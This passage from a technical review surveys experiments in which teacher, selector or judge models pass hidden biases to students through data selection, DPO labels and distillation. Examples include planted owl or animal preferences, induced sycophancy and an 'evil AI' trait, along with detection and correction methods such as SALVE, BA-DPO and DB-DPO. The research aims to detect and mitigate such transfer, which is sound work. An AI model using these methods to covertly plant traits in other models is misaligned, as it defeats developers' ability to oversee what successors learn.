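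Feng and colleagues suggest that restrictions on training favour simple changes to the model, and that a liking for owls is a simple change. For each set-up, they report results at the learning rate that produced the most mentions of owls, excluding rates at which the student stopped writing coherently. Their figures are therefore closer to the most a student could inherit than to what a typical developer would see.

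### Recovering the hidden instruction

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, tested more harmful traits and asked whether a developer could detect them in the data. They had OLMo-2-1B-Instruct score 740,000 pairs from Tulu 2.5 using a system prompt that called for extreme sycophancy, meaning constant agreement with the user, and kept the top 25,000 (3.4%). They built a second subset with a prompt describing an evil AI, and used 25,000 random pairs as a control.

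They trained five students on each subset: the teacher itself and four unrelated models, including ones with seven and eight billion parameters. The sycophancy test had 500 factual questions in which the user suggested an answer but expressed doubt about it. They measured how much more accurate the student was when the suggestion was right than when it was wrong. Students trained on the selected subsets showed more of both traits than untrained students and students trained on random pairs. The teacher was much smaller than most of the students, so a selector doesn't have to be the stronger model to pass on a preference.

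Random pairs are a good control here because, with an empty system prompt, the two brackets in the formula are identical and every pair scores zero. An unbiased copy of the teacher would therefore give no basis for choosing one pair over another. However, the filters Hu and colleagues list cover duplicates and length, not content, so some of the selected pairs may show flattery openly. That would make the sycophancy result less surprising than the owl result.

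To find the hidden instruction, Hu and colleagues froze the model's weights and searched for a system prompt that would explain the selected pairs. Their method, SALVE, first trains 256 vectors in place of the system prompt's tokens. It then asks the model to put these vectors into words and keeps the wordings that give the lowest DPO loss.

To score each recovered prompt, Claude Sonnet 5 read it and predicted five changes in the trained model's behaviour. In a second call, the same model judged whether any prediction matched the real trait. The prompt's score is the share of ten such trials that produced a match.

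For sycophancy, SALVE ran three times on each student. Nine of the 15 recovered prompts scored 0.8 or higher, and five scored 0.1 or lower. One prompt with a perfect score included the instruction to "agree with every single thing I say", while another from the same model asked for mean replies. SALVE recovered at least one prompt scoring 0.8 or higher from every student, but because some runs scored low, a developer would need several runs to rely on the method. On random pairs, SALVE almost always returned generic prompts with scores near zero.

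### A bias added on purpose

In all these experiments, the researchers deliberately gave the teacher a bias and selected pairs only by how well they matched it. The results show that selection alone can pass on a preference, but not how much is passed on when pairs are selected by an ordinary quality score.

The retailer keeps 5% of its exchanges, a share similar to the 3.4% and 10% that the researchers kept. The main difference is that a preference for apologetic replies would make up only part of the retailer's score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the top 5% average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean. If the preference accounts for 10% of the variance in the scores and is independent of the rest, its correlation with the score is √0.1, or 0.32. The kept exchanges would then be, on average, 0.32 × 2.06 = 0.65 standard deviations more apologetic than the original ones. If it accounts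 for 1% of the variance, the shift is 0.21. Even a preference that makes up a small part of the score can therefore noticeably change the data, but this calculation doesn't show how much of that change reaches the student.

The method also fails on some data. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) used it to look for subsets that would make a student sycophantic, measured by how often the student abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. On Tulu 2.5, the selected pairs made students more sycophantic than random pairs did. On a second dataset, where a large Qwen3 model had written every chosen answer and a small one every rejected answer, selection made no meaningful difference.

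Ordinary training on the second dataset had already raised the student's rate from about 12% to 35%, although nobody had planted a bias. Blank and colleagues conclude that the signal was spread thinly across the dataset, so a random subset carried it too. For the same reason, using the scores to remove the most sycophantic pairs had little effect unless much of the data was removed.

### Scores that react to wording

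Ordinary selectors try to measure quality, and many of them don't use a stronger model. One common measure, Instruction-Following Difficulty (IFD), compares how predictable an answer is with and without the instruction. For an instruction x and an answer y of T tokens, it is

$$\text{IFD} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\log P(y_t\mid y_{<t},x) - \log P(y_t\mid y_{<t})\big]\right)$$

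where y_{<t} stands for the tokens before position t. A value of 1 or more means that the instruction doesn't help to predict the answer, and developers discard those examples. Below 1, they prefer high values, because the model still finds the answer hard to predict after reading the instruction. Like Logit-Linear Selection, IFD compares log-probabilities with and without a piece of context, but nobody has put a hidden preference into it.

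Fu, Hamman and Dutta found in *T-SHIRT* (2025) that IFD can depend on superficial wording. In one example, replacing "average" with "mean" in an instruction to find the average of four whole numbers made the score drop sharply. They also point out that if the instruction raises the log-probability of every token by only 0.01, the score is 0.99, which looks excellent even though no token depends much on the instruction. In one dataset of 52,000 examples, the instruction changed the log-probability of about 22% of the answer tokens by no more than 0.01.

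One selection method ignores the least informative tokens, adds small random changes to each example's internal representation, and prefers examples whose scores stay high and stable. Students trained on the 5% of the data it selected beat those trained on the full dataset by up to 5.48 points on average across eight benchmarks. GPT-2, a 2019 model far weaker than the students, computed the scores for all 52,000 examples in about 40 minutes on one graphics processor.

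The "average" example shows that the problem exists, but not how common it is or whether it has a consistent direction. If a scorer consistently prefers formal words, the student's training data will become more formal.

### How well raters agree with people

Other developers do ask a stronger model to rate quality. Fu and colleagues mention two selection methods, ALPAGASUS and DS², that use OpenAI's models, and a third, DEITA, that trains its own scorers on ratings from ChatGPT. One safeguard is to check such ratings against human judgement, as *Judging Quality Across Languages* (Ali, Brack and colleagues, 2025) did for web pages used in pre-training.

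Fifteen trained annotators rated the educational value of 511 English documents from 0 to 5, with three ratings per document. At least two of the three ratings matched for 78.5% of the documents. The researchers then machine-translated the documents into 35 languages and asked several language models to rate every version. They measured the models' agreement with the human ratings by rank correlation, which is 1 when two raters put the documents in the same order.

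The smallest model, with three billion parameters, did significantly worse than all the others. Apart from one eight-billion-parameter model, the raters' performance varied little between languages. Gemma-3-27B-it ranked the documents best but was relatively poor at giving the exact score. That weakness matters little for a filter that keeps the top-ranked documents.

Ali and colleagues trained small models to rate web pages, using ratings from three large models with 24 to 70 billion parameters, because running the large models over the whole web would cost too much. On average, the small models' ratings matched human ratings slightly better than the large models' did, but the match was noticeably worse in Irish, Maltese and Basque, probably because the text encoder they were built on was trained on little text in these languages. A filter that ranks Irish pages less accurately will keep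 more bad pages and discard more good ones. Two-billion-parameter students trained on the filtered text did better than those trained on text chosen by hand-written rules.

High agreement can hide a strong bias against a small group of documents. Suppose a rater orders all 511 documents as people do, but moves five from the middle to the very bottom because of their dialect. The rank correlation falls only from 1 to 0.985, but a filter that keeps the top half or two-thirds could lose all five. The documents were also translations of the same English pages, so this comparison doesn't cover pages first written in a language such as Irish about subjects that English pages rarely discuss.

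Ali and colleagues tested how well the raters ranked documents and how well the students performed, but not whether the filter removed certain topics, dialects or viewpoints. To find that out, researchers would have to compare these groups at equal quality, then test students trained on the filtered data.

### When random selection does as well

A developer who suspects a scorer of bias could pick examples at random instead. In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) measured how much this would reduce performance. Starting from a few examples of a target task, they selected between 500 and 10,000 similar examples from a large pool and trained Llama-2-7B on them. They compared three ways of measuring similarity on five tasks, including mathematics, coding and questions in several languages.

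Selection usually beat random choice when the budget was small, but as the budget grew, random subsets often matched or beat many popular methods. The most reliable measure, LESS, compares how each example would change the model's weights. It gave the best results on three of the five tasks, but two simpler measures equalled or beat it on a different data pool. With both simpler measures, the examples ranked least similar to the target task sometimes gave the lowest loss on it.

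None of the three measures used a stronger model, so these results don't show whether a strong model's ratings would beat random choice.

| Score | Model that supplies it | Stronger than the student? |
|---|---|---|
| IFD, in Fu and colleagues' experiments | GPT-2 | No |
| LESS and RDS+, in Nayak and colleagues' experiments | The student's own base model | No |
| EMBED, in Nayak and colleagues' experiments | A small text encoder | No |
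| Educational value, in Ali and colleagues' experiments | Small raters trained on the ratings of much larger models | The original raters are |
| ALPAGASUS, DS² and DEITA | OpenAI models, or scorers trained on ChatGPT's ratings | Yes |

The retailer's 5,000 exchanges fall in the upper part of the range that Nayak and colleagues tested, where random choice was often competitive. A random sample would pass on none of the scorer's preferences, though the student would still learn any bad habits common among the retailer's staff. The old exchanges also vary widely in quality, and a random 5,000 would contain about the same proportion of poor answers as the full 100,000.

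## Experiments in which the teacher reviews answers

A teacher that reviews answers, here called the judge, passes on only one bit per comparison, but a small bias in the same direction each time can still change the student a great deal.

### From the prompt to the verdict

Suppose the retailer's student writes two equally good replies to "My kettle arrived broken", one of them more confident in tone. The retailer can ask the judge to compare them directly or to score each one separately. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found that changes in style swayed judges more often in direct comparisons. They recorded which of two answers to open-ended questions each of four open models preferred. They then had another model rewrite the losing answer to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and asked the judges again. The verdict flipped in about 35% of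 direct comparisons, but in only about 9% of cases when the judges scored each answer separately.

Some of the rewritten answers may have been better. A second test avoids this problem, because software confirmed that both answers followed the same formatting instructions, the only criterion the judges were told to use. When the judges scored the answers separately, they gave both the same score 85% to 93% of the time. In direct comparisons they declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, and they often chose by style in the rest. A developer can therefore avoid many of these style-based verdicts by scoring answers separately and discarding pairs with equal scores, though separate scores can miss small but real differences.

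Examples in the judge's prompt can also bias its verdicts. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a judge accepted or rejected a fixed set of answers after reading a few labelled examples. Its acceptance rate matched the human consensus when a quarter or half of the examples were labelled "Yes", but it accepted too many answers when three quarters were. According to the paper, the examples added to the judge's existing tendency to say yes, which is why examples skewed toward "No" didn't cause the opposite error. Only one set of examples leaned toward acceptance, so this is weak evidence for a general rule.

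### From the verdict to the weights

DPO can turn a slight lean in the labels into a strong habit. Take pairs of replies that are identical except that one includes an apology, and let m be the share of pairs in which the judge picks the apology. The DPO loss is lowest when the student's implied preference matches that share:

$$\sigma(\beta\,\Delta) = m \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Delta = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\ln\frac{m}{1-m}$$

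Here Δ is the change in the student's log-odds of writing the apologetic version, compared with the frozen copy. When β = 0.1, a common setting, dividing by β multiplies the judge's lean by ten.

| Judge picks the apology | Student that apologized in 10% of replies | Student that apologized in 50% of replies |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 50% |
| 52% | 20% | 69% |
| 55% | 45% | 88% |
| 60% | 86% | 98% |

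Random mistakes leave m at 50% and don't change the student's habits.

These figures assume that training continues to the optimum, but it usually stops earlier. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) tested how far a student gets in practice. They added signatures to existing answers and had 60 simulated annotators with a planted preference for certain first names vote on them. On pairs that differed only in the signature, the annotators chose names typical of women about 72% of the time and names typical of Black Americans about 67% of the time. The student, a model with half a billion parameters, started out using each kind of name about half the time. After 1,000 steps of DPO, it gave them probabilities of 96% and 99% respectively. The probability for women's names reached 96% even though the log-odds had risen by only 3.3, compared with the 9.5 that the formula predicts.

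### A neutral student and a biased judge

*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge could pass on a preference when the student's answers were unrelated to it. The student, an unmodified copy of Qwen 2.5 7B, had to continue sequences of numbers and wrote five answers to each prompt. The judge was a second copy of the same model, with a system prompt saying that it loved cats, lions or pandas.

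The judge didn't write a verdict. Instead, the researchers calculated how much the animal prompt changed the log-probability it gave to each sequence:

$$\Delta s = \log P(\text{numbers}\mid\text{animal prompt}) - \log P(\text{numbers}\mid\text{neutral prompt})$$

The sequence with the highest Δs became the chosen answer, and the one with the lowest became the rejected answer. Hu and colleagues used a similar method, Logit-Linear Selection, to pick pairs from an existing dataset, but here the pairs come from answers the student has just written.

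The researchers trained two students using each set of pairs. The normal student learned from the original labels, with SFT on the chosen answers or DPO on the pairs. The swapped student learned from the same pairs with the labels reversed. A control student was trained on answers picked using only the neutral prompt. SFT used up to 10,000 examples and DPO up to 30,000.

The researchers then asked each student for its favourite animal in 50 differently worded multiple-choice questions, with a phoenix and a penguin as the other options. The table gives the change in preference for the judge's animal relative to the control, first for the normal student and then for the swapped one. The paper doesn't state the units, but they appear to be percentage points.

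| Training | Cat | Lion | Panda |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | +0.90 / −0.32 | +1.98 / −0.28 | +1.04 / −0.31 |
| SFT, second round | +0.89 / −1.03 | +2.56 / −1.15 | +1.45 / −0.45 |
| DPO | +5.47 / −7.87 | +9.51 / −3.73 | +0.29 / −1.07 |
| DPO, second round | +5.94 / −2.30 | +5.46 / −4.12 | −0.19 / −0.37 |
| SFT, then DPO | +2.13 / −4.44 | +8.01 / −4.12 | +4.47 / −0.01 |
| For comparison: SFT on numbers written by a biased teacher | +6.52 | +1.40 | +4.64 |

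The control and normal students saw different kinds of sequences, which alone might have changed their answers about animals. The control's training answers were picked for being likely, while the normal student's were picked for a difference between two likelihoods. The swapped student rules out this explanation. The normal and swapped DPO students saw exactly the same sequences and differed only in which one of each pair was labelled better, so any effect of training on numbers in general should have pushed both the same way. In the first round they moved in opposite directions for all three animals, so the direction of the labels must have mattered. The case is slightly weaker with SFT, because the swapped student trains on the rejected sequences and never sees the chosen ones.

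With DPO, the distance between the normal and swapped students was about 13 points for cats and lions but only 1.4 for pandas. Magistrali and colleagues compare these distances with the effect of training on numbers written by a biased teacher, and find that labels had the larger effect for cats and lions. But each distance combines a push toward the animal with a push away from it. For the normal student alone, labels had a larger effect than the teacher's own text for lions, a slightly smaller one for cats and almost none for pandas.

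In the second round, the students from the first round wrote new sequences, the judge scored them and training continued. The distance grew for all three animals with SFT (from 1.2 to 1.9 points for cats) but shrank for all three with DPO (from 13.3 to 8.2). According to the paper's abstract, traits strengthen over repeated rounds, but this happened only with SFT. The paper's error bars cover variation between the 50 questions but not between training runs, so some of the differences between animals and rounds may be due to chance.

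The result may not carry over to judges as developers normally use them. When the researchers asked the judge to choose between two answers in words, the effect mostly disappeared or reversed. They compared the normal and swapped students on each question and expected the normal student to favour the animal more on most questions. It did so on 0% of questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. When the judge had been fine-tuned to love the animal and also had the system prompt, the figure rose to 84% for lions and 62% for pandas, but only to 2% for cats.

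### When the judge's whole score is the reward

Magistrali and colleagues also isolated the bias by subtracting a neutral judge's score, which a developer does not have. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used the judge's full score. Their student wrote eight lists of numbers or invented words for each prompt. The judge, the student's own base model with a preference for one animal, scored each list by its log-likelihood. Training used group relative policy optimization, a common form of reinforcement learning, to favour the lists that scored above the average for their prompt. For comparison, they trained a second student under a judge that preferred a different animal.

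The judge's preference for an animal accounted for only 0.4% to 4% of the judges' total effect on the student, but it passed to the student in 17 of the 46 valid combinations of model, animals and type of text. When the researchers removed only the part of the reward that differed between the two judges, the preference no longer passed to the student.

The effects were very small. A typical effect changed the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by a factor of about 1.07, and in several combinations the animals the student named barely changed. However, judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers changed what the student wrote.

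The judge's preferences among the numbers were largely the same whether it was told that it hated an animal or that it loved the animal. Much of the bias seems to come from the presence of the animal's name in the prompt. This would make it hard for a developer to predict from the judge's instructions what a student will learn.

Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge and student came from different model families. Using an unrelated judge may therefore help keep the student from picking up preferences hidden in meaningless text. It is less likely to help with ordinary replies, because preferences did pass between unrelated models when the teacher selected pairs from normal preference data.

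### A preference that nobody planted

Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, looked for the same kind of inheritance in Tulu 3 8B, an open model that people actually use. Its developers released a copy after each training stage. For the DPO stage, GPT-4o rated answers from 22 models, and the top-rated answer to each question became the chosen answer. Parikh asked GPT-4o to recommend brands in 42 categories. Where GPT-4o's favourite differed from that of Tulu's base model, Parikh had the copy from each stage choose between the two brands. DPO moved Tulu's choices 8 points toward GPT-4o's favourite (90% interval 2 to 14 points).

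The training data contained almost no brand recommendations, so Tulu can't simply have copied them. But GPT-4o's ratings may not be the cause of Tulu's recommendations. Parikh also found that 102 models tend to recommend the same brands as one another, and the models that wrote the answers may recommend the same brands as GPT-4o. Training a control student on the same answers with another judge's ratings would help to separate the effect of the ratings from that of the answers. Parikh also queried a later version of GPT-4o than the one that rated the data.

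### Judges trained on GPT-4's verdicts

A retailer with millions of replies to review may find a strong judge too expensive and train a small one on the strong judge's verdicts. Because the small judge is itself a student, it can pick up bias from the strong one and pass it to every model it reviews.

In *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral-7B to judge in this way. Each training example contained two answers, along with a teacher's verdict and written reasons. The teacher was GPT-4 in one version and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo in another. They tested for bias with pairs made up of a deliberately bad answer from GPT-4 and a better one from another model. A judge that favours GPT-4's writing will often pick the bad answer.

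To separate the effects of the verdicts and the written reasons, Liu and colleagues trained more judges using only pairs where both teachers had given the same verdict, so the labels were identical but the reasons differed. The table shows how often each judge picked the better answer.

| Training data | GPT-3.5-Turbo as teacher | GPT-4 as teacher | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoJ, all pairs | 26.9% | 18.2% | 8.7 |
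| AutoJ, same verdicts | 23.0% | 18.0% | 5.0 |
| Preference Collection, all pairs | 31.4% | 25.3% | 6.1 |
| Preference Collection, same verdicts | 32.0% | 24.7% | 7.3 |

The GPT-4-trained judge did worse in every row, but it agreed with people more often on ordinary test questions, so a developer who checked only general accuracy would have chosen the more biased judge. On MT-Bench, it agreed with people 70.0% of the time, against 69.5% for the other judge, after training on all of AutoJ, and 73.4% against 68.1% for Preference Collection.

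Written reasons alone were enough to produce a gap, but the role of the labels is less clear. Liu and colleagues conclude that both contribute, because the gap was smaller when the labels were identical. On AutoJ it fell from 8.7 points to 5.0, so one could attribute 5.0 points to the reasons and 3.7 to the labels. But the GPT-4-trained judge hardly changed there, and the gap narrowed because the other judge got worse. On Preference Collection the gap grew slightly. Filtering for identical labels also removes the pairs on which the teachers disagreed, which changes the training data in other ways.

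All these scores are below the 50% expected from guessing. Mistral-7B scored only 32.2% even without this training, so the bad answers misled judges in general, and not all of the errors reflect a preference for GPT-4.

The proposed remedy, AGDe-Judge, adds a second model, the assistant. It trains a small model on pairs where the teacher and the assistant agree, then discards pairs that the small model rates as not clearly different in quality. The assistant also lists serious flaws in both answers and rewrites the teacher's reasons to account for them. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the assistant, this raised the score on the bias test from 18.2% to 39.1%. Filtering the labels alone reached 27.4%, and rewriting the reasons alone reached 33.5%. These results are better evidence that both matter than the earlier comparison was.

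Training a judge only on verdicts from the small open model Qwen2.5-7B worked nearly as well, scoring 36.0% compared with 37.3% for AGDe-Judge with Qwen as the assistant. The full method mostly improved general accuracy, for example raising agreement with people on one set of chatbot comparisons from 56.5% to 60.8%. A retailer worried mainly about favouritism toward GPT-4 could get most of the benefit by using another teacher.

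### Length and formatting in human labels

Both judge models and people often favour long answers. Ferrara and colleagues' main test on real data used MultiPref, whose annotators are human. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), MultiPref had a pool of 227 annotators, and two people with graduate degrees in the relevant field and two ordinary crowd workers compared each pair of answers. The test with names used 60 simulated annotators. Neither experiment used a real judge model's verdicts, so the results show how DPO handles biased labels in general and don't measure how biased machine judges are.

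When one answer in a MultiPref pair had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, the annotators chose the longer one 73% of the time. The longer answer is sometimes better, so not all of this preference is bias. DPO on these labels made the smaller student's answers a third longer, from 289 to 385 tokens on average.

BA-DPO tries to prevent this by adding one number, θ, to the DPO loss. Write u for the expression inside σ in the ordinary loss:

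$$-\log \sigma(u + \theta\,d)$$

Here d is 1 if the chosen answer is the much longer one, −1 if the rejected answer is, and 0 if their lengths are similar. Training adjusts θ along with the student. If annotators usually pick long answers, θ becomes positive, which makes a win for a long answer less surprising. Such a win then changes the student less, and a win for a short answer changes it more. The developer discards θ after training.

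Ferrara and colleagues checked whether the student had still learned to prefer longer answers by measuring how well it predicted people's choices on new pairs of answers. A student with this bias will predict those choices more accurately when the two answers differ in length than when they don't. The gap in the table is the difference between the two accuracies, and is ideally zero.

| Method | Tokens, 0.5-billion student | Gap in points | Tokens, 8-billion student | Gap in points |
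|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 289 | – | 310 | – |
| DPO | 385 | 12.6 | 378 | 9.5 |
| BA-DPO (two versions) | 335–341 | 0.1–1.9 | 344–347 | 3.4–4.6 |
| R-DPO | 311 | −4.0 | 317 | −3.8 |

BA-DPO removed about half of the added length. R-DPO, an earlier method that penalizes length directly, removed more, but its negative gap suggests that it taught the student to prefer short answers. In the test with names, where the correct result was known, BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of the change that DPO had caused.

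The annotators favoured Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, about as strongly as they favoured length, but DPO barely changed how often students used it. In the smaller student, the rate rose from 58% to 62%, which is within the variation between runs. The student still learned to prefer formatted answers when comparing two, with a gap of 6.6 points that BA-DPO reduced to almost zero. The strength of a bias in the labels is therefore a poor guide to how much it will change the student's writing.

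BA-DPO works only on biases the developer specifies. When the researchers corrected for the bias involving women's names but not the one involving Black Americans' names, the student lost only 28% of the first and kept almost all of the second. The labels also can't show whether people are biased toward long answers or are right to prefer them, because the votes would be the same either way, so the developer has to decide whether to treat that preference as a bias.

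Human labels are noisy as well as biased. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that annotators disagreed about which answer was better in about 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of pairs in HelpSteer2, another human-labelled dataset. This disagreement may partly average out, but the shared preference for longer answers does not. A fair test of a machine judge would therefore compare a student trained on its labels with one trained on human labels for the same pairs. If both students' answers become a third longer, the machine judge's length bias is no worse than that of people.

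### Correcting machine labels with a few human ones

A developer who trusts human labels but can afford only a few can use them to estimate the judge's bias. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, do this with a method called DB-DPO. The judge labels a large set of N pairs, and also labels the n pairs for which human labels exist. With ℓ for the DPO loss on one pair, the corrected loss is

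$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{machine set}} \ell(\text{machine label}) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{human set}} w\,\big[\ell(\text{machine label}) - \ell(\text{human label})\big]$$

Suppose the judge picks the apologetic reply in 70% of otherwise equal pairs and people pick it in 50%. The first sum pushes the student toward apologies. The second sum uses the human set to measure this 20-point difference and subtracts it, so on average the student trains as if the judge had picked the apology half the time. This correction works even if nobody knows in advance that the bias concerns apologies.

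The weight w is needed when the two sets contain different kinds of replies, as they would if the human labels came from an older dataset. It makes human-labelled replies count more when they resemble those in the machine set.

The size of the human sample limits how precise the correction can be. If the judge and people disagree on 35% of such pairs, 1,000 human labels estimate the 20 points with a standard error of about 1.8 points. DPO would amplify whatever error remained, and in the earlier table a lean of 2 points took a student from 50% to 69%. In Xia and colleagues' theory, under its more favourable conditions, the part of the error due to the human sample shrinks as √(ν/n), where ν is the rate at which the judge and people disagree and n is the number of human labels. A judge that disagrees with people a quarter as often therefore needs only a quarter as many human labels for the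 same precision.

The theory also assumes that both sets have the same mix of prompts and that the human set covers every kind of reply found in the machine set. It further assumes that people's choices follow the standard model behind DPO, in which the probability of preferring one reply to another depends only on the difference between their quality scores. A second method, DIPO, drops this last assumption by directly estimating how often people would prefer the student's replies to the original model's.

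Xia and colleagues used a sentiment model as the trusted source for film reviews, and Claude Haiku 5.5 for summaries and dialogue, instead of collecting new human labels. They gave a weaker judge a different bias in each task, so it agreed with the trusted source only 63% to 67% of the time. Trusted labels made up 20% of the data. The table shows how often the trusted source preferred the student's text to a comparison text.

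| Task and planted bias | DPO on mixed labels | DB-DPO | DPO on trusted labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, favours the first answer | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries, favours long ones | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Dialogue, favours text the judge finds likely | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

DB-DPO closed 29% to 55% of the gap to a student trained entirely on trusted labels. Even with only 5% of the labels trusted, it raised the win rate for summaries from 67.1% to 69.5%. A second judge, GPT-6 Luna, which was not used in training, also rated the corrected students higher, though for dialogue the difference was within the margin of error. These are overall win rates, so they don't show how much of the planted bias toward long summaries remained in the students.

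DB-DPO treats the trusted labels as correct. If those labels came from MultiPref's annotators, who prefer long answers, the correction would pull the student toward long answers, and the retailer would need something like BA-DPO to remove that bias.

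## Experiments with planted errors in on-policy distillation

A judge's preference for long answers is spread over hundreds of tokens, so it is hard to see where the student learns it. On-policy distillation (OPD) grades every token separately, so researchers can plant an error at one point in the teacher's answers and check the same point in the student's. *ErrOPD* (Li, Jiang and colleagues) used this method to test the prediction that a student learns a rare error quickly under forward KL and slowly under reverse KL.

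### A list that ends one item early

The models had to score eight items, such as products matching a shopping query, and return the IDs and scores in a machine-readable list. The researchers fine-tuned each teacher on lists, a fifth of which stopped after the seventh item. The teachers then left out the last item in 19% to 22% of their own answers. The students, which had learned from complete lists, left it out in at most one of 808 answers.

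The researchers trained each student with OPD from the same starting weights, using forward KL in some runs and reverse KL in others. Both kinds of run lasted 42 steps of 128 prompts and used text written by the student. The researchers then sampled four answers to each of about 200 new prompts and counted the short lists. The table gives the rise in percentage points, averaged over three to five runs. The last column is for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the teacher's answers, which is only a rough comparison because it started from an earlier version of the student.

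| Student and teacher | Teacher's error rate | Reverse KL | Forward KL | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7B and 4B | 19.4% | under 0.05 | 13.4 | 19.8 |
| Llama, 3B and 8B | 21.8% | 0 | 19.6 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3.5, 0.8B and 9B | 22.0% | under 0.05 | 19.7 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3.5, 2B and 9B | 22.0% | 0 | 16.4 | 23.2 |
| Qwen3.5, 4B and 9B | 22.0% | −0.1 | 14.8 | 22.6 |
| Olmo 3, 7B and 32B | 20.8% | 0 | 23.4 | 20.0 |

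The pattern held with a worse teacher, which ended the list early in 78% of its answers. The error rate of students trained with forward KL rose by 63 percentage points, while students trained with reverse KL made no errors in their test samples.

A dropped item is a formatting error, so Li and colleagues also planted a wrong value in SQL, a language for querying databases. In 12.9% of the relevant samples, the teacher wrote "LIMIT 2" instead of the correct "LIMIT 1". The resulting query still runs but returns the wrong answer. After training on prompts where this choice came up, forward-KL students made the error in 13.5% of samples and reverse-KL students in none of 1,700. With ordinary prompts, where the choice came up only one time in eight, forward-KL students took 84 training steps to reach a similar rate, and reverse-KL students still showed no errors after 210.

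The student's version of an error can differ from the teacher's. One teacher replaced the seventh item's ID with a particular made-up ID, ten tokens long, in 18.5% of its answers. Forward-KL students never wrote that ID, but they wrote some other nonexistent ID in 12.3% of their answers. They had learned to depart from the real ID but had little chance to learn what came next, because under OPD the teacher can only grade a continuation once the student has written the beginning. Another teacher added a fixed sentence after some of its SQL queries, and its forward-KL students mostly added a second query instead. A developer who searched only for the teacher's exact mistake would have missed both errors.

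### Enlarging the gradient at one point

The reverse-KL students did learn from their teachers. In the Qwen3 runs, the average gap between student and teacher fell by about 9% over all tokens except the one after the seventh item, mostly where the student was writing scores. At the point after the seventh item, the gap fell by less than 1%, compared with 72% to 80% under forward KL. The training was not simply too short, because SFT on the teacher's answers, with the same starting point, number of steps and learning rate, raised the error rate by 10 points.

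The theory is that students rarely learn the error under reverse KL because the gradient is too small at the point where the error occurs. The decision whether to end the list after seven items makes up 0.6% of the positions in the Qwen3 student's text. It receives about 0.1% of the total gradient under reverse KL, but 5% to 14% under forward KL. To test the theory, Li and colleagues ran reverse KL again and enlarged the gradient at that decision to the size it would have under forward KL, without changing its direction or the gradient anywhere else. The Qwen3 students then made the error in 20% of their answers and the Llama students in 24%. Without the change, the Qwen3 students had made it in 2 of 4,000 answers and the Llama students in none of 2,424.

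Tripling the gradient at that point was enough to bring the Qwen3 students' error rate to 7%, though the overall size of each training step hardly changed.

The researchers also made the opposite change, shrinking forward KL's gradient at the decision to the size reverse KL would have given it. The Llama students stopped acquiring the error, but the Qwen3 students still made it in 8.8% of their answers, about half as often as before. So in Qwen3, training on other tokens also pushes the student toward the error through the shared weights.

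A developer might mix forward and reverse KL to keep the student's output varied, but this loses much of reverse KL's protection against the teacher's errors. The Qwen3 students' error rate rose by 9.6 points with 5% of the weight on forward KL, and by 19.3 points, to about the teacher's level, with 20%.

### Longer training and rare starting errors

The theory also predicts that reverse KL only delays an error. When Li and colleagues extended training to 210 steps, three of eight Qwen3 runs acquired the early ending and finished with it in 17% to 20% of answers, close to the teacher's rate. The other five ended early in at most one answer in 800. No run finished between these rates, so one run's result is a poor predictor of the next. When the teacher provided its probabilities for every possible token, not only the one the student wrote, all five runs acquired the error by step 84.

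Results differed in other model families, and the experiments don't explain why. On the same task, the student acquired the error over 210 steps in two of eight Olmo 3 runs and one of 24 Llama runs. Song and Zheng describe a related delay with deliberately compromised teachers. Limiting how strongly such a teacher's grades can change the student slows the transfer in some settings but doesn't reliably prevent it.

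A student that already makes the error occasionally is much less protected. The researchers built several Qwen3 students with different starting error rates and trained each with reverse KL for the original 42 steps. They did the same with a larger Qwen3.5 student.

| Student | Error rate before training | Rise after 42 steps, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.05% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.11% | 11.7 |
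| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.3% | 19.8 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.09% | 0.1 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.33% | 14.7 |

Transmission therefore rises from almost none to a great deal somewhere between 0.05% and 0.33%, depending on the model. Li and colleagues recommend measuring, before distilling, how often the student makes each of the teacher's errors. This takes a large sample when errors are this rare. If a student makes an error in 0.11% of its answers, a developer has to sample about 2,700 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

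### A common correction that carries a rare error

A student that never makes an error can still learn it quickly from a faulty teacher if training often corrects a related decision. Li and colleagues tested this with a Qwen3 student that often continued a list past the eighth item but never stopped after the seventh. Training with reverse KL against the faulty teacher taught the student to end the list, but after 42 steps it also ended the list one item early in 9% of its answers. A control teacher without the planted error corrected the overrun just as completely, and its students almost never stopped early.

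The control rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that any training to stop sooner would have made some lists too short. It also shows why a low rate of one error before training is not enough to rule out a problem with the teacher. In the earlier example, the retailer would have to check for missing return addresses after training as well as before.

### Training past the teacher

Some developers try to make the student better than its teacher by exaggerating the difference between the teacher and the untrained student, a method called reward extrapolation. With p for the teacher's probability of a token, q for the student's and q₀ for the student's before training, the reward becomes

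$$\log\frac{p}{q} + (\lambda-1)\log\frac{p}{q_0}$$

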